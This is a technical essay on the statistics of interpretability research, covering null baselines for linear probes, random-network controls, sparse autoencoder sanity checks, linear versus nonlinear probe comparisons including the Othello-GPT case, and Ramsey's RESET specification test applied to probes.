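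Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, which helps a network that has to store many features. Garg and colleagues use such directions to prove that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of coordinates. But since random directions already have this property, near-right angles between feature directions are weak evidence that training arranged them.

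### Right angles between meaningless concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the linear representation hypothesis to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". They computed a vector for each concept from the vectors a model uses to score possible next words. Their theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and they found this in the language model Gemma-2B.

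Golechha and Nandi (*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, 2024) ran the same code on emotions and on categories made of random words. The nonsense categories also produced right angles, as did joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. Gemma-2B has 2,048 coordinates, so two random directions are usually close to perpendicular, and their cosine has a standard deviation of 0.022.

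Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same geometry after replacing the trained word vectors with random ones. They attribute this to whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the word vectors vary equally in all directions. Whitening brings the word vectors closer to orthogonal, and orthogonal word vectors produce this geometry for any category. Suppose an arbitrary category contains three words whose vectors a, b and c are orthogonal and have length 1. If the category's vector is their average m, then m · a and m · m are both 1/3, so m · (a − m) = 0 whatever the words mean.

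An author of the criticised paper replied in the comments on Golechha and Nandi's post and described three new baselines:

- Random parents: the comparison replaces "animal" with an unrelated concept. The cosines were no longer zero, which the author took as evidence that high dimension does not explain the result.
- Shuffled word vectors: each word receives another word's vector, but the smaller category still lies inside the larger one. The right angles remained, as the example with m would predict.
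- Shuffled word vectors with split data: the two categories' vectors now come from separate sets of words. The right angles disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

The random-parent baseline is weak. Lee and colleagues point out that a random vector r is nearly orthogonal to the "mammal" vector v, so (v − r) · r is close to −r · r, which cannot be zero. If v and r have equal length, this alone makes the cosine between v − r and r about −0.71.

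The split-data baseline is much better evidence for the paper. For "animal" to be orthogonal to "mammal" minus "animal", the "mammal" vector must contain the whole "animal" vector as a component. Vectors estimated from unrelated words would not overlap like this, so the real word vectors must share something that reflects meaning. The author also recomputed the emotion example and found a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness. This is about ten times the standard deviation for random directions, so the two vectors are neither orthogonal nor opposed.

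### From chance to a p-value

The simplest null for a probe is guessing, and Reizinger and colleagues used it to test probes of image classifiers. The probes predicted yes-or-no properties that human annotators had assigned to photographs. Reizinger and colleagues drew ten random subsamples with equal numbers of each answer and ran a t-test on the probes' accuracies, which were significantly above 50 per cent for most properties.

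These p-values are probably too small. All ten subsamples come from the same collection of photographs, so the spread of their accuracies shows how much the result depends on the subsample, but not how much it would change with new photographs. The null of 50 per cent accuracy is also too easy to reject. Reizinger and colleagues ran the probes on untrained networks and raw pixels too, and could decode some properties from them, such as whether a picture is darker or brighter than usual. For those properties, accuracy above 50 per cent is not evidence that training encoded anything.

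A better null keeps as much of the real experiment as possible and removes only the structure of interest. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give a general procedure. The researcher removes the structure at random, repeats the analysis and records the score. After B repetitions, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1).

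Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the real result as one of the draws. If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it is the highest with probability 1/(B + 1). Without the correction, a real score above all 20 null scores would give p = 0, even though this would happen by chance in 1 of every 21 experiments on average.

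The meaning of the p-value depends on what the researcher randomised:

| Null | What stays the same | What it removes | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations and label frequencies | The link between inputs and labels | The activations carry information about the feature |
| Random weights throughout | Inputs, true labels and architecture | Everything the network learned | Training made the feature easier to decode |
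| Random layers above trained word vectors | The same, plus the word vectors | What the later layers learned | Training of the later layers made the feature easier to decode |

Shuffled labels are the weakest of these nulls. If the input determines the feature and the network has not discarded it, a probe trained on enough data with the real labels will usually outperform one trained on shuffled labels.

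Shuffles can also preserve different amounts of structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) compares word vectors with the geometry that a theory predicts for small trees of 15 concepts. One baseline shuffles the vectors across the whole vocabulary, so each tree receives unrelated ones. The real vectors could beat this baseline merely because the words in a tree are related. The other baseline shuffles the vectors within each tree. This is a better test of a claim about hierarchy because it keeps the same 15 vectors and scrambles only their positions in the tree.

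Some nulls preserve everything the analysis measures. Méloux and colleagues list random orthogonal transformations, which rotate or reflect the activations, as a possible null. A linear probe makes exactly the same predictions on the transformed activations if its weights are transformed in the same way. Every null score would therefore equal the real one, and p would be 1 however well the network encoded the feature. This null does suit claims about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes their activations.

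### The dead salmon experiments

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions they tested. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with the language model BERT after randomising all its weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, correlated with the sentiment of the review at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

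The comparison with the salmon is imperfect because a random network computes its activations from the words, whereas a dead fish has no information about the photographs. In a random BERT, each word has its own random vector, so the average of a sentence's vectors depends on whether the sentence contains "terrible". A probe may therefore find a real signal in the input that the network never learned to represent.

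Méloux and colleagues then ran three probing experiments. Each used 20 randomised networks as the null and ten-fold cross-validation, so every score came from held-out data.

For sentiment, they trained a linear probe on each layer of BERT with 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the pretrained network did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks. The difference did increase in the later layers.

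For parts of speech, a probe was trained on each layer to tag the words in 500 sentences. The effects were large compared with always guessing the most common tag, but much smaller compared with random networks. Against random networks, only the middle layers remained significant, and these were also the layers where accuracy on the pretrained network was highest.

The third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. This time the 20 null networks kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above them. Méloux and colleagues report that the word vectors alone contain some geographic information, that random layers make it harder to read, and that the final trained layers give better predictions than the random ones.

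The R² values in this experiment do not fit that account. The paper describes a decrease, but its values rise from about 0.12 for the word vectors to about 0.38 after the random layers. Either one of the numbers or the stated direction must be wrong, so the size of the random baseline is uncertain. The comparison between trained and random layers may still hold.

### What 20 random networks can show

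With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. At a significance level of 0.05, a layer passes only if it scores higher than all 20. If one random network matches its score, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

This makes the sentiment result only weak evidence that pretraining adds nothing. Suppose each random network has a 5 per cent chance of matching a particular pretrained layer. That layer is clearly better than a typical random network, but it has only a 36 per cent chance of beating all 20.

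Testing many layers makes the problem worse. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The smallest possible p-value with B random networks is 1/(B + 1), which means no layer could pass with 20 networks, however good its score. For a layer to pass, B must be at least 239. Since some layers passed in the part-of-speech experiment, Méloux and colleagues cannot have combined their formula with this correction. Running 239 random networks is feasible for a model of BERT's size because they need no training.

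Méloux and colleagues also give effect sizes as Z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a real score exceeds the average null score. For geography, the final layers had a Z of about 25. If null scores followed a normal distribution, this would give an extremely small p-value, but 20 null scores are too few to estimate the far tail of a distribution. The Z-score is useful for measuring the size of the difference, but the p-value from the formula is still no lower than 1/21.

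### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Random networks are also a useful check on methods that look for features without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers often treat these directions as the features that the linear representation hypothesis describes. To measure how interpretable a direction is, they have one language model explain when it is active and another use the explanation to predict where it is active.

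In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions with random weights, including one that kept the trained word vectors. As a further control, they fed fresh random noise into a trained model at every position, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

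For the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. The results suggest that word identity accounts for much of the score. Unlike the noise control, a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so a direction can respond to one word and be easy to explain, such as "active on the word *river*".

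Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each direction's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features, but stayed low in random models. This measure therefore distinguishes trained from random networks, which the usual scores do not.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, called soft-frozen, training could move them, but only while their cosine similarity to those values stayed at least 0.8. These restricted autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts from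 a few directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's output.

The soft-frozen version is a less severe null than it may appear, because the autoencoder can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction. In Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the experiments, directions have 2,304 coordinates, so 0.6 is almost 29 times the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions.

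Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data that was linearly encoded by construction. Each activation had 100 coordinates and was the sum of about 20 active features from a set of 3,200, each with its own direction. When some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding most of the underlying features, and its failure to find them is not evidence against linear encoding.

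### The null must repeat the search

Researchers often train probes on many layers with many settings and report the best accuracy. A null baseline from only one layer and one setting is too low to compare with that result. Suppose a researcher tries 120 combinations, tests each on 200 held-out inputs with balanced labels, and the activations contain no information about the feature. Each accuracy would average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the 120 results were independent, the best would average about 59 per cent.

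The remedy is to compare the best real score with the best null scores. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns all 120 combinations, keeps the highest score and repeats the process B times. This also accounts for the similarity of results from neighbouring layers, which makes the best score lower than it would be if the tests were independent.

The same method reduces the number of random networks needed to test BERT's 12 layers. At each layer, one subtracts the average score of all 21 networks (20 random and one trained), then takes each network's highest remaining value across layers. Comparing these 21 maxima gives a single p-value for the claim that training improved decoding in at least one layer. This p-value can be as low as 1/21 and needs no further correction, but reaching 0.01 would still require 99 random networks.

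In an informal pilot project on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a search for single neurons that promote particular programming idioms seemed to find one for each of the 13 idioms tried. The search covered about 396,000 candidate neurons, but the null used only 500 random directions. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 500 averages about 3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 396,000 about 4.7, so the wider search would tend to produce a higher top score by chance alone. When the null search covered as many candidates as the real one, the neurons hit the idioms at only 0.7 to 1.8 times the random rate.

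For its headline result, the project extracted people's native languages from activations and kept only the answers that independent facts in a database supported. All 55 answers that passed this check were correct. But guessing "French" for everyone passed the check 63 times and was right in 89 per cent of those cases. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore came from the check and from the number of French speakers in the data. A null baseline for such a method has to put its guesses through the same check, because the check raises their precision too.

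### What a rejection leaves open

Rejecting one of these nulls does not establish that the structure is linear, as Lee and colleagues argue. Their example is a test that rejects the hypothesis that embeddings follow a multivariate normal distribution. The test would also reject that hypothesis for points arranged in a circle or in many other nonlinear shapes.

The nulls for probes have the same limit. In the earlier example, where a coordinate was the square root of a rating, the linear probe beat the shuffled-label baseline even though the relationship was curved. If the network computed that coordinate only as a result of training, the probe would also beat the random-network baseline.

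Comparing a trained network with random ones tests what training contributed, so a failure to beat random networks doesn't count against linear encoding either. A random layer can preserve a feature that is already linear in its input, and the definition by Lee and colleagues requires only that some linear probe has a small enough error. BERT's layers could represent sentiment linearly by this standard even if every random BERT did too.

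Baseline tests are still worth running because they remove false positives. Lee and colleagues grant that a statistical test with clear assumptions gives a concrete result, though one of limited scope. In the part-of-speech experiment, comparison with random networks removed many apparent findings and left those in the middle layers. Méloux and colleagues themselves call beating a random network a very low bar. Beating shuffled labels is an even lower bar, but a feature has to clear it before a specification test is informative.

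## Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

After a linear probe beats its baselines, researchers usually check linearity by training a more flexible probe on the same activations. Most use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or two hidden layers. If the MLP scores clearly higher on held-out inputs, they conclude that the activations contain information about the feature that a linear probe cannot extract. If the scores are close, they conclude that the encoding is linear.

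Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) state this rule explicitly in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They trained both kinds of probe to predict spatial relations, such as "above" and "left", from a Llama model's activations on short artificial sentences. Both predicted the relations almost perfectly, which they took as support for the linear representation hypothesis. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) mention the comparison only in a footnote. They tried MLPs in preliminary experiments, reached the same conclusions as with linear probes and then used only linear ones.

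The comparison is an informal specification test. Its null hypothesis is that no probe can predict the feature better than the best linear probe.

### What the gap measures

Suppose the loss is squared error. The best possible prediction is then the average value of the feature given the activation. Write L_lin for the expected loss of the best linear probe and L_best for the expected loss of the best possible predictor. The two are equal only if that average is a linear function of the activation. Researchers cannot observe either quantity. They compare two fitted probes, and each falls somewhat short of its ideal:

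measured gap = (L_lin − L_best) + (linear probe's shortfall) − (MLP's shortfall).

Only L_lin − L_best concerns linearity. The shortfalls depend on regularisation, optimisation and the amount of data.

Overfitting can prevent an MLP probe from detecting a real curve. In the earlier example, where a rating is y = u² and u runs from 0 to 1, a linear probe explains 94 per cent of the variance, so even a perfect MLP could gain only 6 points. If the MLP loses 7 points by overfitting, it scores below the linear probe and the encoding is wrongly classed as linear. This risk is serious in high dimensions. A general quadratic function of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million second-order terms, too many for ten thousand inputs to determine, so the MLP will detect a curve only if its training and regularisation happen to suit that curve.

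Conversely, a linear probe trained with too much regularisation or for too few steps misses some of the information that a linear probe could recover, so a better-tuned MLP outperforms it even if the encoding is linear. Either problem could easily produce a gap as small as the 0.1 points that a hidden layer added in Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment.

The choice of score also matters because AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the inputs. If the probability of a label rises with u, ranking inputs by u is already optimal, however curved the rise, so comparing the probes' AUROCs cannot reveal the curve. A gap in AUROC is also hard to detect when both probes are close to perfect, as in the spatial experiment.

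### PoolBench's threshold

In *POOLBENCH*, Agarwal (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes to decide which concepts to include in a ranking. The benchmark covers 17 concepts and three language models, and it compares methods of pooling, which means combining the activations of all the tokens in a passage into one vector. Before the main comparison, Agarwal trained a linear probe and a two-layer MLP on averaged activations, using the same five-fold split. If the MLP's AUROC was at least 0.03 higher than the linear probe's, Agarwal classified the concept as nonlinear and excluded it from the ranking.

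Six concepts failed on Llama and Gemma. Five failed on Mistral, where film-review sentiment passed with a gap of 0.027. The threshold is 0.03, which is 60 per cent of the smallest difference the benchmark was designed to detect (0.05). But the 95 per cent margin of error for a single fold's AUROC is about 0.028, so a gap just below 0.03 is hardly different from one just above it.

The rule works worst for the hardest concepts. The MLP scored between 0.008 and 0.18 lower than the linear probe for causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and negation density. Agarwal explains that both probes were near chance and the MLP overfitted. Since a negative gap is below the threshold, causation, contrast and hedging were ranked as linear concepts even though the linear probe could not detect them. Legal formality and negation density appear both among the concepts where the MLP was ahead by 0.03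 or more and among those where it was behind, which is contradictory.

"Near chance" also understates the problem, because the probes for four of the five concepts did systematically worse than chance. Their average AUROCs were between 0.39 and 0.41. With 700 passages of each kind, an AUROC of 0.39 is about seven standard errors below 0.5.

The negative gaps may result from how the data were built. For these concepts, the negative passages are copies of the positive ones with the words that indicate the concept removed or replaced. If one version is in the training folds and the other is in the test fold, a probe that has memorised the first will tend to give the second the same label, which is always wrong because the two versions have opposite labels. A more flexible probe would memorise more and so make this error more often. Keeping both versions in the same fold would prevent this.

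### A gap that predicts steering

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compares linear and nonlinear scores on prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". The linear score uses the logit lens, which needs no training and applies the model's final output step directly to an activation from an earlier layer. The score is the share of prompts for which the correct word ranks first. For the nonlinear score, a small trained MLP changes the activation from h to h + f(h) before the same output step.

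On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the gap in accuracy between the MLP and the logit lens at the best layer was 0.14 to 0.24 for four of the five groups of prompts. For geography it was 0.72, with the MLP at 100 per cent and the logit lens at 28. The formula for the MLP's accuracy averages over all prompts, including the 80 per cent used to train it, so memorisation may account for some of the gap.

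Billa interprets a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the logit lens is one fixed linear readout, and a layer may encode a feature linearly along directions that this readout ignores. Two results in the paper suggest that this happens:

- A tuned lens, which adds a trained linear map and a constant before the output step, raised geography accuracy at layer 22 from 26 to 70 per cent.
- An ordinary trained linear probe scored above 93 per cent at every layer for all five groups.

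Billa replies that the tuned lens does not close the whole gap, so some of the encoding must be nonlinear. However, the tuned lens was trained on general web text, while the MLP was trained on the prompts in question. A fair comparison would replace f with a linear map trained on the same prompts.

The study's main finding is that steering tended to have a larger effect for concepts with a higher logit lens score. To steer the model towards an answer, Billa took the average activation for prompts with that answer, subtracted the average for the other prompts, and added the difference to the model's activations. Across 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia, the rank correlation between the best logit lens score and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both the score and the effect were close to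 zero. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three.

Trained linear probes were accurate even in early layers, where steering had no effect, so their accuracy poorly predicted where steering would work. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the trained probe was most accurate raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Steering worked where a feature was aligned with the model's output step. This is a stricter condition than linear decodability, so the failure of steering at other layers is not evidence of a nonlinear encoding.

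### The Othello case

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves. They trained it on the move lists of 20 million randomly played games, without any picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

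Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent of squares at every layer, while nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent. As a control, they probed a network with random weights. The hidden layer reduced the error by at most 2.5 percentage points in that network, compared with 10.6 to 20.5 points in the trained one. The nonlinear probes were therefore not working out the board from the moves by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board, if it had one, was not linear in any simple way.

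Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Instead of black or white, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The ranges of accuracy across layers were:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (per cent) |
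|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2 to 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 63.4 to 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 to 99.6 |

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same pattern in a network they trained themselves. Their linear probes scored about 75 per cent with the labels "black" and "white", and up to 99.5 per cent with "mine" and "yours".

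Some algebra explains the difference. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then m = c·t is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose the network stores m in one coordinate and t in another. The colour is then c = m·t, which is 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of a square and −1 at the other two. As in the earlier square example, no linear probe can reproduce these labels, but an MLP can.

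This also explains why the linear probes for colour levelled off near 75 per cent. On average over a 60-move game, about 47 per cent of the squares are empty. A probe that classified every empty square correctly but was at chance on the colour of each disc would be about 47 + 53/2 = 73.5 per cent accurate.

Both conclusions are therefore correct for their own labels. The MLP does predict colour better than the linear probe, but it may do so by multiplying two linearly encoded features. The result also depends on which positions we test. If we keep only positions where black is about to move, t is always 1 and c equals m, so the same network represents black and white linearly.

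Nanda and colleagues compare this to a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation.

The freedom to redefine a feature could make the linear claim impossible to refute, because one can always look for another feature that the activations encode linearly. A new definition needs support from outside the probe scores. In Othello there is some:

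- The rules are the same for both players once discs are "mine" and "yours".
- Some of the network's attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier moves, look only at every second move, and so at one player's moves.
- Adding the directions found by the linear probes changes the network's predictions to fit the edited board. After the colour of a disc was flipped, predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the intervention.

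Edits made through the nonlinear colour probe worked nearly as well, with 0.12 errors, so the third point does not by itself favour the new labels, "mine" and "yours". The evidence for them is that a much simpler edit was enough and that the other two points are consistent with that result.

### A nonlinear probe with the same number of weights

An MLP usually has many more weights than a linear probe, so a gap may reflect its size. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried to remove this difference. They started from the structural probe of John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, which looks for a sentence's grammatical tree in the distances between word activations. It learns a matrix B so that the distance

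d = ‖B·hᵢ − B·hⱼ‖

is close to the number of steps between words i and j in the tree. To recover a tree, an algorithm links the words in the way that gives the smallest total distance.

White and colleagues replaced d with distances based on kernels, functions that measure similarity as if the vectors had first gone through a nonlinear transformation. This adds no trained weights. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel gives a new distance D with

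D² = 2 − 2·exp(−d²/(2σ²)),

where σ sets the scale. On a multilingual version of BERT, the RBF probe found more of the correct links than the linear probe in all six languages tested. The gain ranged from 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil, and each was significant at the 0.05 level in a paired permutation test. The paper concludes that BERT encodes at least part of its knowledge of syntax nonlinearly.

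This conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula for D makes D increase whenever d does. For any given B, the two probes therefore rank all pairs of words by distance in the same order. The recovered tree depends only on that order, so the linear probe can produce every tree that the RBF probe can by using the same B.

The RBF probe's advantage must come from training, which led it to a better B. White and colleagues note that the RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on nearby words. This helps with finding links, but not with ranking all the distances in a sentence, where the RBF probe did worse than the linear one in three of the six languages. In the formula for the measured gap, the advantage they found is a shortfall of the linear probe, because training found it a worse B even though both probes had the same number of weights.

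Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the kernel probes because they found the description of the distance unclear. They built their own version, which transforms each word's vector before measuring distances, so it can produce trees that a linear probe with the same B cannot. On the last layer of BERT, their probe found 69.7 per cent of the links and the linear probe found 66.7 per cent. On the larger BERT, their probe scored 60.8 and the linear probe 60.1. They did not test whether either difference was significant.

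### Turning the gap into a test

A proper test needs nested models, meaning that the flexible probe contains the linear one as a special case. One choice is

prediction = W·h + b + f(h),

where f is an MLP and researchers train all the parts on the same data. A penalty on the size of f lets the probe fall back to the linear one when the data show no curve. This limits the overfitting that produces large negative gaps. Fitting a flexible regression to the linear probe's residuals follows the same idea.

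Researchers should choose the penalty, the width of f and the length of training using only the training folds, and tune the linear probe just as carefully. Otherwise, the probe with more settings has more chances to fit the test data by luck. Related inputs, such as two versions of one passage or positions from one game, should go in the same fold.

The accuracy gap also needs a paired confidence interval, because both probes are tested on the same held-out inputs. Suppose there are 2,000 inputs, with only the MLP right on 100 of them and only the linear probe right on 60. The gap is 40/2,000, or 2 percentage points, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. If the accuracies are 90 and 88 per cent, ignoring the pairing widens the interval to between 0.1 and 3.9 points.

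With a tolerance of 3 points, a rule like PoolBench's would classify this feature as linear. But the paired interval shows that the MLP is better and that the gap could be larger than 3 points.

Such an interval reflects only the variation from the choice of held-out inputs, and differences in training can matter more. On the same Othello network and with the same colour labels, the best linear probes of Li and colleagues scored 79.6 per cent and those of Nanda and colleagues 75.0. The two teams used different training and test positions, and the 4.6-point difference is larger than many gaps that researchers interpret. Repeating the whole comparison with new training samples and random seeds would show how much the result varies.

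Simulations can then check the procedure on cases with a known answer. To simulate a linear code, one can take activations from unrelated text and add a fixed direction multiplied by the value of an invented feature. A nonlinear code can use two directions, with the feature's values placed around a circle. The procedure should seldom report a gap for the linear code and usually report one for the nonlinear code.

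A simulation can also supply a p-value. Each run keeps the real activations but replaces the labels with the linear probe's predictions plus noise of the same size as its errors, which makes the relation linear by construction. It then repeats the whole comparison. If the real gap between the probes is larger than the gaps from all 99 runs, the p-value is 0.01, provided that the noise resembles the real errors.

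Another simulation should mimic the Othello case by encoding two features along separate directions and using their product as the label. A good test will reject linearity for the product, even though every feature in the activations is encoded linearly.

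## The RESET test and what it would say about a probe

The result of a probe comparison depends on how well the researcher trained the flexible probe. An older approach avoids this dependence by adding a few fixed terms to the linear regression and calculating how much they would improve the fit by chance. It goes back to *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis* (Ramsey, 1969), which showed that several kinds of mistake, such as leaving out a variable or fitting a straight line to a curve, leave residuals (true values minus fitted values) whose averages are not zero. Ramsey's regression equation specification error test, or RESET, checks the residuals for patterns such as those in the earlier example, where y = u² and u runs from 0 to 1.

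### The test step by step

For a probe that predicts a feature y from activations, the usual form has four steps:

1. Fit the linear regression by least squares. Keep the fitted values ŷ and the residual sum of squares, RSS₀.
2. Compute ŷ² and ŷ³.
3. Fit the regression again with ŷ² and ŷ³ as two extra predictors, which gives a smaller sum, RSS₁.
4. Compute F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/q] / [RSS₁/(n − K − q)], where n is the number of examples, K the number of original coefficients and q the number of added ones.

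The null hypothesis is that the added terms have coefficients of zero. *Some Specification Tests for the Linear Regression Model* (Long and Trivedi, 1992) states the conditions for the p-value: the linear model is correct, and the errors are independent and normal with constant variance. Under these conditions, F follows the F-distribution with q and n − K − q degrees of freedom, and its average is close to 1.

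Suppose there are 200 observations and 10 original coefficients, and the two added terms lower the residual sum of squares from 120 to 110. The numerator is 10/2 = 5 and the denominator is 110/188 ≈ 0.585, so F ≈ 8.55. With two added terms, the p-value is (RSS₁/RSS₀) raised to the power (n − K − q)/2, which here is (110/120)⁹⁴ ≈ 0.0003, so the test rejects linearity at any common significance level.

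RESET uses powers of the fitted value to keep the number of coefficients small. Nine coordinates have 45 squares and pairwise products, and thousands of coordinates have millions. The fitted value is a weighted sum of all the coordinates, so its square contains all those terms in fixed proportions and adds only one coefficient. In the y = u² example, the linear fit is ŷ = u − 1/6. Its square is u² − u/3 + 1/36, and a regression that contains ŷ², u and a constant can reproduce u² exactly.

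The researcher has to choose how many powers to add. Ramsey recommended going up to the fourth. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, simulated curves of several shapes and found that this works well for simple bends but much less well for a curve with many turns. They recommend going up to the sixth, which gave the test higher statistical power for every shape.

### A probe for latitude

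Machine-learning researchers use RESET. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025), for instance, applies it to check whether a relationship needs a second-order term. There seem to be no published applications to probes, so the applications below are worked examples.

The activations in the latitude experiment by Méloux and colleagues have 768 coordinates, so a least-squares probe has 769 coefficients. With 5,000 places, the test has 2 and 4,229 degrees of freedom. If the square and cube of the predicted latitude removed just 1 per cent of the residual sum of squares, F would be about 21 and the p-value less than one in a billion.

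Such a rejection would be evidence only against a linear probe for latitude in degrees. A network might place cities on a globe and store each city's height above the equatorial plane, which is proportional to the sine of its latitude. In a probe for degrees, the cube of the fitted value would then pick up the difference between the angle and its sine. A probe for the sine of the latitude would pass the test on the same activations.

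Economists know this dependence on scale well. The slides *Regression Specification Error Test (RESET test)* (2014) give a textbook example in which house prices depend on lot size, floor area and the number of bedrooms. RESET rejects the linear model (F = 4.67, p = 0.012). With price, lot size and floor area in logarithms, the test no longer rejects the model at the 0.05 level (F = 2.57, p = 0.083).

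The standard RESET also assumes that the errors have constant variance, which is doubtful for places because a probe probably makes larger errors on obscure villages than on capitals. In Long and Trivedi's simulations, strongly unequal variances made the standard test reject correct models too often, and more so as the sample grew. They prefer a robust version, which removes from ŷ² and ŷ³ everything that the coordinates predict linearly, then tests whether the remainder correlates with the probe's residuals. It uses the squared residuals to estimate how much that correlation would vary by chance. This version had reasonable false-alarm rates with about 50 observations or more.

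A probe's errors also tend to be correlated between neighbouring towns. If it puts one Norwegian town too far south, it will tend to put nearby towns too far south as well, so 5,000 places contain less information than 5,000 independent ones would. The robust version of the test does not correct for this, so the researcher would have to treat each country or region as a cluster when estimating the variance.

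### Penalised probes and probes with too many coordinates

Méloux and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so makes the unmodified test invalid. Suppose that y = u exactly, with u spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the penalty shrinks the slope from 1 to 0.8. The residuals then contain 0.2u. Over this range u and u² have a correlation of 0.97, so the squared prediction will appear to explain the residuals. A researcher who regresses the residuals on powers of the prediction would reject linearity even though the relation is perfectly linear.

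Refitting with the same penalty does not restore the F-distribution, because the number of coefficients no longer measures how freely a penalised probe can fit the data. If there are clearly more examples than coordinates, the researcher can instead add the squares and cubes of the ridge probe's predictions to an ordinary least-squares regression on all the coordinates. Ridge predictions depend on the labels only through the least-squares fit, and with normal errors that fit is independent of the least-squares residuals. The F-distribution therefore holds if the researcher fixed the penalty strength in advance or chose it on other data.

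Other penalties, such as the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero, cause further problems. *A Two-Step Projection-Based Goodness-of-Fit Test for Ultra-High Dimensional Sparse Regressions* (2024) warns that lasso estimates may not be even approximately normal. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019) warns that bias in lasso residuals can shift a test statistic substantially even when the model is correct.

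No repair of this kind works when a probe has as many coordinates as examples. Least squares then generally fits every label exactly, so all the residuals are zero and F is undefined. Shah and Bühlmann (2015), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, point out that there is then no nonlinear alternative to test against without an added restriction, such as that only a few coordinates matter. Tests for that setting exist, but they work differently from RESET.

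Shortly before that point, the test still runs but has little power to detect a curve. With 5,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, the linear part of the regression can absorb about four-fifths of any added term, which leaves the equivalent of about 900 examples for detecting the curve.

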